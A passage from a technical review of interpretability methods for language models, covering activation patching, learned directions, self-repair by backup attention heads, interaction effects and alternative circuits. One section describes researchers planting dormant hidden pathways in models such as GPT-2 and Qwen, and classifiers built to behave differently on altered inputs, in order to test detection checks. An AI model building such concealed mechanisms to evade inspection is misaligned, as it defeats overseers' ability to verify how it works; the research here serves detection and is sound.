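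Moving the first patched activation to the nearest weighted average of natural A activations removes the effect. Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that the hidden unit caused the effect. But the same step removes the second success, which used no hidden unit, because the circuit's total is zero at the midpoint between its two natural A inputs. Forcing an activation back toward natural ones can therefore hide a normal mechanism as well as an abnormal one.

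A patch can also have a dormant effect that appears only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the circuit with a third class, C, and a number that represents context. With natural activations, the model never predicts C when that number is below 1. After the patch to the first B input, it predicts C when the number exceeds 0.75, so a test that used only context values of 0.75 or less would miss the effect.

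Whether a shift matters depends on the claim. In slides for a conference talk, Grant and colleagues contrast finding "a computational pathway that does X" with finding "the computational pathway that does X". Unit 3 can produce an A prediction, but natural A inputs never use it, so it supports only the first claim.

### A learned direction that creates its own pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how a learned direction can activate a hidden pathway. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

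h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only h₃ carries x to the output. The first unit varies with x but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second unit would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always 0, so it is dormant.

Suppose the input is 1, and the analyst patches from a run with input 5 along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. This raises h₁ + h₂ from 1 to 5 and splits the increase equally between the two units. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because the patch adds half of the difference in the disconnected unit, h₁, to the dormant unit, h₂. Patching h₃ would give the same output, so the direction misleadingly appears to be where the network stores x.

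Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its neuron space are disconnected, meaning that changes along them don't affect the MLP's output.

Makelov and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by using DAS on the IOI task to look for the signal that determines which of the two names the name movers attend to. They patched between prompts that differ only in the order of the names, which should make the model prefer the wrong name. They searched the neurons of the MLP in layer 8 (counting from 0), which contributes little to the task, and the residual stream after that layer. The table gives the average percentage fall in the logit difference. A fall of more than 100% means the patch tends to make the model prefer the wrong name.

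| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The learned MLP direction seems to carry almost half of the signal, yet patching all the MLP's neurons slightly helps the model choose the right name. Removing the disconnected part of the direction removes most of the direction's effect, although that part has no effect by itself. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The residual stream direction passes these tests. No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from all later components, so for the removal test they removed the part that doesn't affect the name movers' queries.

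### The reply by Wu and colleagues

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) consider these results ordinary facts about geometry, not illusions. Natural activations vary in many directions that the next layer ignores, so a faithful direction will often have a disconnected part too.

They apply the removal test to h₃ in the small network. The disconnected part of (0, 0, 1) is (0, −0.4, 0.8), and removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this remainder raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. The test therefore seems to reject the direction that both groups accept as correct.

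That result depends on the length of the remainder, which Makelov and colleagues rescale to 1 before patching. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling makes the discrepancy larger, but in this example it removes the discrepancy, because the rescaled patch gives an output of 5. The misleading direction also passes the rescaled test, since a network with one output has only one connected direction. This network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works.

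Wu and colleagues also object that patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream direction. They consider this a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues argue that such a signal is usually spread across several components, so a component that consistently halves the logit difference matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own. Their defence is reasonable, because the average logit difference was about 3.5 and nearly half of that is a large shift.

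A stronger objection applies to a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. A direction fitted to one pair may only force one particular answer. Wu and colleagues recommend learning a direction from many examples and testing it on new ones, as the IOI experiment did.

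The two groups largely agree about GPT-2 itself. When Wu and colleagues ran their own search, they also found almost no information in the MLPs about the names' order. This supports the view that the 46.7% effect doesn't reflect what the MLP normally does.

### Planting pathways in real models

In a real model, nobody knows which successful patches use a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created known cases by adding hidden pathways to GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations. Slack and colleagues similarly built deceptive classifiers that followed one rule on real rows and another on altered copies.

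The models had two tasks. In one, they chose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, they chose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Each planted configuration had 24 hidden units in an MLP layer after the patched site. If x is that layer's input at the last token and u is a chosen direction, the unit computes

a = ReLU(u · x − b)

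where b is slightly larger than the highest value of u · x on any benchmark prompt. The unit therefore outputs zero on all of these prompts and can become active only if an intervention pushes x beyond its normal range. Liu and Chen used four kinds of pathway:

- Silent pathways use new units that affect the output directly.
- Hijacking pathways add their signal to one existing neuron.
- Distributed pathways spread it over 64 existing neurons.
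- In-range pathways spread it over 128 neurons and keep each one within its natural range.

Switching the pathway off shows whether an intervention depends on it. If the intervention produces the intended answer only when the pathway is on, Liu and Chen count it as a wrong-mechanism success.

They then tested whether various measures could identify these cases without that information. Several measures, including the distance to the nearest natural activation, look only at the patched site. Their own measure, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at what happens afterward. For each answer, they record the range of every later MLP neuron at the last token, from the 0.1st to the 99.9th percentile over natural prompts with that answer. They rerun the patched model while clamping each neuron to its range for the answer the patched model gave, and compute

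HPC = (margin before clamping − margin after clamping) / typical natural margin

The margin is the logit difference in favour of that answer, and negative HPC values count as zero. Suppose a patch gives "she" a margin of 4, clamping lowers it to −1, and the typical margin is 3. HPC is then (4 − (−1))/3 = 5/3, and the patched model no longer answers "she" after clamping. Harmless shifts score zero because they don't affect later neurons.

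The table compares the measures by AUROC, the probability that a wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a genuine one. Random scores would give 0.5. The first two results columns give the lowest and highest AUROC across silent, hijacking and distributed pathways, which all push individual neurons out of their normal range.

| Model and task | Nearest distance, visible pathways | Clamping, visible pathways | Clamping, in-range | Projection and clamping, in-range |
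|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, gender | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, is/are | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, is/are | 0.50–0.53 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, is/are | 0.60–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
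| Qwen2.5-7B, is/are | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

In most settings, distance from natural activations was worse than guessing at separating wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones, because the wrong-mechanism successes were often closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change determine the answer, while the model's own mechanism often requires a larger one. The strength of the planted pathways probably contributes too. Liu and Chen set the first three kinds so that exceeding the normal range by one standard deviation changed the logit difference by about 3, and a weaker pathway would require a larger change to have the same effect.

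When failed interventions were included, distance identified interventions dominated by a visible pathway with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84. It failed to identify them among successful patches, which researchers use to draw conclusions about mechanisms.

Clamping worked well on visible pathways, but the result for silent ones was almost guaranteed because clamping a unit that is normally zero switches it off, so the hijacking and distributed pathways are a better test. The exact scores are also uncertain. When Liu and Chen pooled all GPT-2 gender interventions instead of averaging over configurations, the AUROC for visible pathways was only 0.68 to 0.77. Rerunning one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware lowered its AUROC from 0.86 to 0.76.

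### When every neuron stays in range

In an in-range pathway, each neuron has an ordinary value and only the combination is abnormal, so clamping neurons one at a time may change little.

Liu and Chen tried to fix this by projecting each later layer's activation onto the directions in which its 30 nearest natural neighbours vary before clamping. This raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on the is/are task in Qwen, but it stayed close to chance for gender in GPT-2 and Qwen. The last two results rest on limited data, because only three of five GPT-2 configurations and six of 24 Qwen configurations had enough wrong-mechanism successes to score.

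### Learned directions find the shortcuts

DAS is especially likely to use a hidden pathway because it searches for any direction that gives the intended answer. On the gender task with visible pathways, most of the margin came from the planted units in 81% to 100% of its successes. On the is/are task, where the models' own signal was stronger, that share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen.

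Liu and Chen also made DAS search outside the directions that carried most of the genuine signal. On the gender task in GPT-2, it still succeeded on 12% to 26% of examples with visible pathways, always mainly through the planted units. A hidden pathway can also work on new prompts, so high accuracy on them doesn't show that DAS has found the model's own mechanism.

One possible remedy is to penalise unnatural activations while learning the direction. Grant and colleagues do this using the distance between the patched activation and an average of natural activations that have the intended properties. In a seven-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced the shift without reducing accuracy. They caution that hidden pathways may remain even when the shift is smaller, and Liu and Chen's results at the patched site support that caution.

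Liu and Chen instead penalised unnatural activations in later layers. In GPT-2, the penalty cut the share of gender successes that relied mainly on visible pathways from at least 98.5% to less than 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty worked only when the search could use the genuine signal. When they excluded that signal, at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied on the planted pathways.

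### Models without planted pathways

Liu and Chen then applied the clamping test to the original models, adding the IOI task for all but Pythia-1.4B. They counted a successful intervention as relying on out-of-range activity if its HPC was above 1, meaning that clamping removed more than a typical natural margin. No successful full patch met this criterion in any model or task. For mean-difference patching and DAS, at most 0.8% of successful interventions did in any model and task.

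Even the restricted version of DAS showed no such reliance in GPT-2 or Pythia. In Pythia-6.9B, it succeeded 2,232 times with only the strongest direction of variation and the ordinary DAS direction excluded, and none of these successes had an HPC above 1. This is probably because the genuine signal extends beyond the excluded directions, as Wu and colleagues would expect.

Qwen was the exception, with an HPC above 1 in 49 of 154 successes on the is/are task and 10 of 71 on the gender task after the same exclusions. All of these cases came from patches at the last token, and they involved normally active neurons outside their usual ranges, not normally silent neurons. Liu and Chen call them candidates because later layers may have reacted to the clamping itself and inflated the score.

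The same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes through visible planted pathways, but at most 2.6% of those through in-range ones. Given the low numbers for ordinary patches, these patches therefore rarely depend on individual neurons leaving their range, at least in these models and on these tasks. Whether they depend on unnatural combinations is unknown.

### A check for a patching experiment

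Published checks often examine only the patched site. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that patched activations in Gemma 3 had 0.91 to 1.10 times their original length, within the natural variation of 0.90 to 1.11. It also reports cosine similarities above 0.99 and calls them well within the natural range, although that range started at 0.997. The paper's better argument is that patching shifted activations similarly at several token positions but had an effect at only one. This makes general disruption an unlikely explanation, but a hidden pathway could also depend on one position.

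*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) provides software that flags patched activations far from natural ones and labels them pernicious if their effect is large. That label is unreliable, because patching the right component also has a large effect. The software would also miss a patch that succeeds through the wrong mechanism while keeping activations close to natural ones.

A more informative check follows the patch through the later layers:

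1. Collect several thousand natural prompts, separate from the test prompts, and record each later neuron's range for each answer. With fewer prompts, the extreme percentiles are unreliable.
2. Clamp the neurons on unpatched prompts. If this changes the output much, the ranges are too narrow.
3. Run each successful patch with and without clamping. Inspect those that lose their answer or have an HPC above 1.
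4. Repeat the test after projecting the later activations onto nearby natural ones.
5. For a learned direction, also patch the whole component and test the direction without its disconnected part.
6. Plant a few pathways of known strength and measure how many the check finds.

Once the ranges are known, the basic test takes one extra forward pass per patch. Reporting how far the activation at the patched site is from its normal range is still useful, because it can reveal gross errors such as an activation ten times its normal size.

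A patch can pass the check without using the model's normal mechanism. Liu and Chen clamped only MLP neurons at the last token, so they could have missed a hidden pathway through attention or another position. In the two largest models, they examined only about half of the later MLP layers. A patch can also pass when each neuron's activation is within its normal range but the combination is unnatural, and a dormant effect may appear only in contexts that the analyst didn't test.

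Failing the check isn't conclusive either, because clamping can disturb a normal computation. A hidden pathway may be acceptable if the analyst only wants to control the model's output, as long as it works reliably in the contexts where they plan to use it.

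## Measuring how components depend on one another

A patching score measures a component's effect while the rest of the model is in one particular state. The score can be very different in another state, even if every activation stays within its normal range. Researchers first noticed this when they removed attention heads that clearly mattered and the output hardly changed.

### Backup heads and self-repair

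Three name mover heads in GPT-2 small copy the right name to the output in the IOI task. Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that removing all three doesn't ruin the answer, because backup name movers take over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that without the three name movers, the average logit difference falls only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

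Single-head scores are therefore too low for both groups. A name mover scores low because the backups compensate for its loss, and a backup scores low because it has little to compensate for while the name movers are working. Occlusion fails in the same way on the OR game.

McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation in 2023 and called it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda published the most systematic study in 2024. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes their finding that some late MLP neurons oppose an earlier head, and that this opposition weakens when the head is removed. Rushing and Nanda also attributed part of self-repair to layer normalisation, and concluded that the process is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

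### Noising equals denoising plus an interaction

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) worked out how much a patching score depends on the rest of the model. We can treat one head, H, as a player and everything that bypasses it as a second player, R. R consists of the other heads in the same layer and the residual stream, which carries earlier outputs past H. Later components aren't separate players, because they compute their outputs from what H and R supply.

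Each player can have its clean or its counterfactual value, which gives four runs:

| Run | H | R |
|---|---|---|
| v(∅) | counterfactual | counterfactual |
| v({H}) | clean | counterfactual |
| v({R}) | counterfactual | clean |
| v({H, R}) | clean | clean |

The two patching effects are

denoising effect = v({H}) − v(∅)

noising effect = v({H, R}) − v({R})

Subtracting the first from the second gives

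noising − denoising = v({H, R}) − v({H}) − v({R}) + v(∅)

The right-hand side is the interaction between H and R, the same Möbius coefficient that measures how much a pair of words adds beyond their separate effects. The noising effect therefore equals the denoising effect plus the interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues take their terms from causal mediation analysis, where the noising effect is called the natural indirect effect and the denoising effect is called the pure indirect effect.

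The interaction can be almost as large as the effect itself. For the name mover L9H9 (layer 9, head 9, both counted from 0), the averages over 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts were

2.575 − 2.281 = 0.294

Putting head L9H9's clean output into the counterfactual run raises the logit difference by 2.575. Removing that output from the clean run, which is called noising, lowers the difference by only 0.294, because other heads compensate for most of the loss. An analyst who used only noising would conclude that L9H9 is a minor component.

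Vaidyanathan and colleagues don't compute Shapley values, but these figures determine one. With two players, the Shapley value is the average of the denoising and noising effects:

(2.575 + 0.294) / 2 = 1.43

This is the head's fair share when the total effect is split between the head and everything else, but it doesn't predict the result of either experiment. It also isn't the head's Shapley value in a game with all 144 heads as players, because that value averages over many mixtures of clean and counterfactual heads, and these four runs include none of them.

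### Which heads each ranking misses

The next table gives both effects for seven heads, with their ranks among all 144. The last column is the two-player Shapley value, calculated in the same way.

| Head | Group | Denoising (rank) | Noising (rank) | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | 1.43 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | 0.31 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | 0.30 |
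| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 0.60 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 0.55 |
| L4H11 | Previous token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | 0.23 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | −1.43 |

Noising undervalues the heads that copy names. It ranks the name mover L9H6 third from last, because replacing that head in a clean run improves the logit difference. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers rank 4–12 with denoising but 15–128 with noising.

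Denoising misses most of the heads that detect the repeated name. Noising puts all nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads in the top 26, but denoising puts only L5H5 there. This is because the counterfactual prompts contain three unrelated names with no repeat, so a restored signal about a repeated name has little to act on. Even if that signal redirected the name movers' attention, the prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John" for them to copy. Restoring a name mover's clean output, by contrast, supplies "Mary" directly.

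The denoising effect also varied widely across prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, its standard deviation was larger than its average.

The two rankings agree much better when the paired prompts are similar. In GPT-2 small, their rank correlation was 0.92 on IOI when the counterfactual prompt swapped the two names, but 0.51 when it used unrelated names. On a subject-verb agreement task where only one word changed between singular and plural, the correlation was 0.996. It was lower in some larger models, at 0.15 for GPT-2 medium on IOI with unrelated names and 0.10 for GPT-2 XL on Greater-Than.

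Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a bound that accounts for this pattern:

|interaction| ≤ (change in H) × (change in R) × (largest curvature of v between the four runs)

The first two factors measure how far changing the prompt moves the head's output and its bypass, so the interaction is small when the prompts are similar. If v is linear in the residual stream, the curvature is zero, so the interaction is zero however different the prompts are.

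Choosing similar prompts hides part of the circuit. When the names are swapped, noising ranks none of the four induction heads in the top 26, though it ranks one of them, L5H5, second when the names are unrelated.

Tests on Tracr models can miss interactions too. The Tracr compiler stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so the effects of different components are mostly additive. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 programs, and in 99 of them every interaction was smaller than 0.00001. A method that ignores interactions can therefore do well on these models but fail on a trained one.

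### Removing many heads at once

The effect of patching several heads together depends partly on interactions among those heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the logit difference fell by 3.68 when they gave all 144 heads their counterfactual activations, but by 4.75 when they patched only the 26 heads of the IOI circuit. Patching all the heads had the smaller effect for 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

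The difference comes from the 118 heads outside the circuit. Patching them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, so they help in that case. Once the circuit is removed, patching them raises the logit difference by 1.08, so they must have been pushing the model toward the wrong name.

These figures give two different measures of the circuit's importance. Keeping only the circuit preserves (3.68 − 1.44) / 3.68 = 61% of the effect of all the heads, while removing only the circuit destroys 4.75 / 3.68 = 129% of it. Both percentages are valid, and they differ because what the outside heads contribute depends on whether the circuit is intact, as in the first test, or removed, as in the second.

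Readers of the paper's tables need to watch the signs. Its interaction for a single head is positive when the head and the rest of the model need each other, but its interaction between two patched components is negative when they need each other. In the AND game, for example, the first formula gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The second takes the loss from removing both players and subtracts the two separate losses, which gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. It is safer to report how a head's effect changes when another part is missing:

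| Head | Noising effect | Part also patched | Noising effect then |
|---|---|---|---|
| L5H5, induction | 1.08 | S-inhibition head L8H6 | 0.58 |
| L10H2, backup | 0.05 | Three name movers | 0.31 |
| L11H2, backup | −0.36 | Three name movers | 0.24 |
| L10H10, backup | 0.11 | Three name movers | 0.10 |
| L10H7, negative | −1.25 | S-inhibition head L8H6 | −0.62 |
| L10H7, negative | −1.25 | Three name movers | 0.27 |

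A chain of components produces the pattern in the first row. L8H6 reads the signal from L5H5, so removing either head reduces the effect of removing the other. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head followed this pattern. It can occur even in a linear model. If A passes a signal to B and B passes it to the output, removing either one removes the whole signal, and removing both has no further effect.

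L10H2 and L11H2 behave like backups, becoming more useful once the name movers are removed. L10H10 and two of the other three backups that most resemble name movers do not, as their effects changed by at most 0.02. Yet all four of the backups that most resemble name movers have a smaller noising effect than denoising effect, which seems to be a sign of redundancy. A single head's interaction shows that the head depends on something else in the model, but doesn't identify what.

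The negative name mover L10H7 does less harm without L8H6, and it starts to help without the name movers. Its noising effect is larger than its denoising effect, which is also true of the induction heads. But without the S-inhibition heads, the induction heads become less helpful, while L10H7 becomes less harmful.

MLPs can also compensate for each other. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied the early MLPs of GPT-2 small on the Greater-Than task, where previous researchers had described these MLPs mainly as a chain. Ablating MLP 1 lowered the output measure by 0.374, ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is more than the sum of the separate effects (0.891). Scores for single MLPs therefore understate the combined effect of these two.

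### Testing every coalition of ten heads

With few enough players, an analyst can measure every coalition. Aghilar and colleagues did this for ten heads of the IOI circuit, chosen to cover five of its roles. They replaced each of the 1,024 possible subsets of these heads with average activations, and repeated this for five samples of prompts. The whole experiment took about 21 minutes on one ordinary processor.

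The next table shows how much a head adds to the logit difference in its worst context, by itself and in its best context.

| Head | Group | Smallest gain | Gain alone | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | 0.32 | 0.47 | 1.82 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.22 | 0.37 | 1.51 |
| L4H11 | Previous token | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0.44 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | −0.25 | −0.24 | 0.78 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | −1.21 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

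Six of the ten heads raised the logit difference in every context: the four S-inhibition heads, the induction head and the duplicate token head. The three name movers and the previous token head each lowered it in at least one context. L9H6 lowered it by as much as 1.21 and never raised it by more than 0.19, which fits the head's negative noising effect in the experiment by Vaidyanathan and colleagues.

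For each pair of heads, Aghilar and colleagues also recorded the strongest synergy and redundancy in any context. The induction head and the S-inhibition heads had an average synergy of 0.383 and almost no redundancy, as expected of heads in a chain. The duplicate token and induction heads had a redundancy of 0.226 and no synergy, which fits Wang and colleagues' earlier description of them as two routes for detecting the same repeated name.

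Two of the paper's other conclusions don't follow from its numbers. It describes heads such as L10H0 and L4H11 as nearly invisible to activation patching. But its patching score is the gain from keeping one head while replacing the other nine with averages, which is the added-alone score. The usual noising test instead removes one head from a working model. On that test, L4H11 ranks seventh and L10H0 tenth in the results of Vaidyanathan and colleagues.

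In Aghilar and colleagues' ten-head analysis, heads with the same role showed more synergy than redundancy, although they also call such heads mainly redundant. Average synergy was 0.27 and redundancy 0.17 among the name movers, and 0.20 and 0.04 among the S-inhibition heads. In an analysis with 26 heads, synergy and redundancy within these groups were about equal.

### Finding backups by removing what they replace

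Nobody can test every coalition of 144 heads, and even the pairs number 10,296. The method in *Conditional Co-Ablation* narrows the search. The analyst names a set of heads S, such as the three name movers, and the method looks for heads that matter more once S is gone. The score of a candidate u is

(size of u's effect with S removed) − (size of u's effect with S present)

The size of an effect here is how much the ablation changes the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so measuring it doesn't require the right answer. A completely dormant backup has no effect while S is present, so its score is its whole effect after S is removed. An irrelevant head scores zero. In general, a score computed only from single heads in the intact model can't distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant head.

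The change in u's effect on the output equals the sum of all interactions between u and members of S, from pairs up to the full group, so the method captures larger interactions without listing them. Each candidate requires two ablated evaluations, and all candidates share two more, so testing the 141 heads other than the name movers takes 284 evaluations.

On IOI, the method ranked a documented backup head above another head with a probability (AUROC) of 0.941. The best score from the intact model reached 0.665, and the best score measured only after removing the name movers reached 0.767. The method depended on removing the right heads, since its AUROC fell to 0.40 when the researchers removed other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at a similar depth. Holding layer normalisation fixed raised the method's AUROC to 0.983, so renormalisation doesn't explain how it finds backups.

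Some of this agreement is built in, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers and looking for heads whose effect then passed a threshold of 2%. A second experiment doesn't rely on their labels. After removing the name movers, the researchers held eight heads at their normal outputs so that those heads couldn't compensate. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90 for the eight heads that the method ranked highest, 0.57 for the documented backups, and 0.27, with a large uncertainty, for random heads. The method apparently found heads that compensate more than the documented backups do.

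The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. The scores agreed with measured repair in eleven of twelve further tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight models other than GPT-2, the method completed circuits for repeated sequences better than random heads did, but it beat a stronger comparison, the model's next-best induction heads, in only five. The method can extend a partial circuit but can't find a circuit from scratch, because the analyst has to know which heads to remove.

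### Whether a backup switches on

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the backup in "self-repair" is only doing what it always does, rather than detecting the damage and switching on, as the term suggests. Suppose an upstream head writes a signal of 1 and a downstream head always subtracts 30% of whatever it reads. The output is 0.7. Removing the upstream head lowers the output by 0.7 instead of 1, because the subtraction disappears with the signal. The downstream head seems to have repaired part of the damage, although its rule never changed.

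To test this, they had four language models of seven to nine billion parameters judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried more than half of the total effect. Ahmad and colleagues changed the core's activations in steps, from their normal value (λ = 1) through the midpoint between a true and a false statement (λ = 0) to the value for the opposite statement (λ = −1). At each step, they measured the contribution of later parts of the model, mainly neurons, and fitted a straight line:

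contribution = own part + γλ

The contribution of a part that switches on after damage should stay flat until the signal falls below some level, whereas that of a part with a fixed response should follow a straight line throughout. Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the core. Lines fitted to the contributions at 1, 0 and −1 predicted those at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of the range. In GPT-2's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach also followed a line, all with negative slopes.

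This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least for these tasks and for intermediate changes. But a backup can still be dormant in normal runs rather than opposing the answer. If its own part is 0.3 and γ is −0.3, it contributes 0 at λ = 1 and 0.3 at λ = 0. The law describes how the contribution changes, whether or not the component was active before. Ahmad and colleagues chose the parts for the words they promote or suppress, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for other parts.

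In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers partly reverse each other's outputs during ordinary runs in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral. They didn't find this in GPT-2, the source of much of the evidence on backup heads, so it can't explain self-repair in general.

### Keeping the interaction or removing it

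Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend studying interactions rather than controlling for them, though they accept that a truly modular description of a component would require such control. They cite a study in which alcohol appeared to cause a stomach infection in younger people and prevent it in older people. A single average across ages would have hidden this difference, which was the most useful finding.

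Each way of removing the interaction also loses information. Using only denoising removes it from the score but misses the heads that detect the repeated name, and using similar prompts hides the induction heads. The Shapley value divides the interaction among the components, so it doesn't show whether they cooperate or duplicate each other. A full search over combinations avoids these losses but is impossible in large models.

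The interaction between two components also depends on how the output is measured. Suppose each of two heads adds 2 to a logit difference that starts at 0. The logit difference is 0 with neither head, 2 with either one and 4 with both, so the interaction is zero and the heads look independent. If the model chooses only between two names, the corresponding probabilities of the right name are 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. On this scale, the second head adds much less than the first, so the interaction is −0.28 and the heads look partly redundant.

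Interactions are also hard to interpret without other knowledge. In the IOI circuit, heads with the same role mostly have similar interactions, but researchers had already identified those roles. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that other tasks may not have such clear groups.

Reporting both the noising and denoising effects is still worthwhile, since it takes only one extra patched run per component. A large gap between the two effects indicates that a component's importance depends on the rest of the model. Patching that component along with its suspected partners can then show what it depends on.

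### Several circuits for one behaviour

If components can replace one another, more than one circuit may reproduce the same behaviour. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for such circuits in GPT-2. After finding one set of edges that solved the IOI task, they searched again with a penalty for reusing those edges.

The two circuits they report have 1,158 and 1,289 edges. With all other edges set to zero, both circuits scored the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either circuit, while two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. Across 20 searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues also found pairs of accurate circuits with little overlap on eight other tasks, and conclude that a discovered circuit is one of many possible mechanisms.

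Their smallest circuit, which has three edges and answers 86.7% of the prompts correctly, shows why accuracy alone may not support this conclusion. The edges run from the input to the first MLP, from there to the value input of L10H7, and from L10H7 to the output. L10H7 is the negative name mover, which lowers the logits of the names it attends to. Its query and key inputs are replaced with zeros, so it should attend equally to every token. It would then lower the logit of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary", which occurs once. The circuit would therefore get the right answer by counting names, whereas in the full model L10H7 makes the right answer less likely.

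Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%, almost the same as removing all three. This matches a game in which any two of three players are enough to win, so each edge has an occlusion score near zero but a Shapley value of about 23 percentage points. The interaction is surprising for edges on a single path, because cutting the last edge already stops the path from reaching the output, so cutting an earlier one as well should add little.

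Removing all three edges from the circuits found earlier lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%. Chen, Jin and colleagues also searched for new circuits without any of these edges, but found none above 80% accuracy on the full task. When they searched separately on prompts that name the recipient first and prompts that name the subject first, they found accurate circuits again. They take this as evidence that no edge is indispensable. But within each group, the right answer is always in the same position, so a circuit could succeed without detecting which name repeats.

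Circuits found with a stricter criterion overlap more. Using Edge Pruning, Chen, Jin and colleagues trained some IOI circuits only to prefer the right name and others to match the model's probabilities for every token. The minimum overlap between circuits was 6% with the first goal and 34% with the second. Some of the alternative circuits therefore exist only because the looser test doesn't measure most of the model's output.

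Circuits with different edges can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a prompt such as "A B C D … A B C" should continue with "D". They grouped words by how often they occur in the training data and searched for circuits separately in each frequency band. They ran three searches for each combination of five Pythia models and five sets of words, which gave 75 circuits.

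The circuits for copying rare words were larger and used different edges, but edges found for one frequency band also worked for the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands showed no reliable difference in what the circuits computed. Repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits, which suggests that much of the variation came from the search rather than from how the model copies rare words.

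Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In those six, the same tests found that the circuits differed in function as well as structure. This makes the negative result for word frequency more convincing, though the tests would not detect differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

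The result also depends on whether the analyst tests only the exact edges in a circuit. If the analyst keeps every outgoing edge of each component with at least one selected edge, accuracy can be up to 85 percentage points higher than with the selected edges alone. The extra edges can hide what is missing from the circuit and make it impossible to tell whether the selected edges matter.

The two searches had different goals, which may explain why Bayat Makou and colleagues found a shared core while Chen, Jin and colleagues found almost no overlap. Chen, Jin and colleagues penalised shared edges and scored circuits by whether they favoured the right name. Bayat Makou and colleagues used no such penalty and kept an edge if removing it noticeably changed the probability distribution over next tokens. An analyst who finds two circuits with few edges in common should run each on the other's prompts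 before concluding that the model has two mechanisms.
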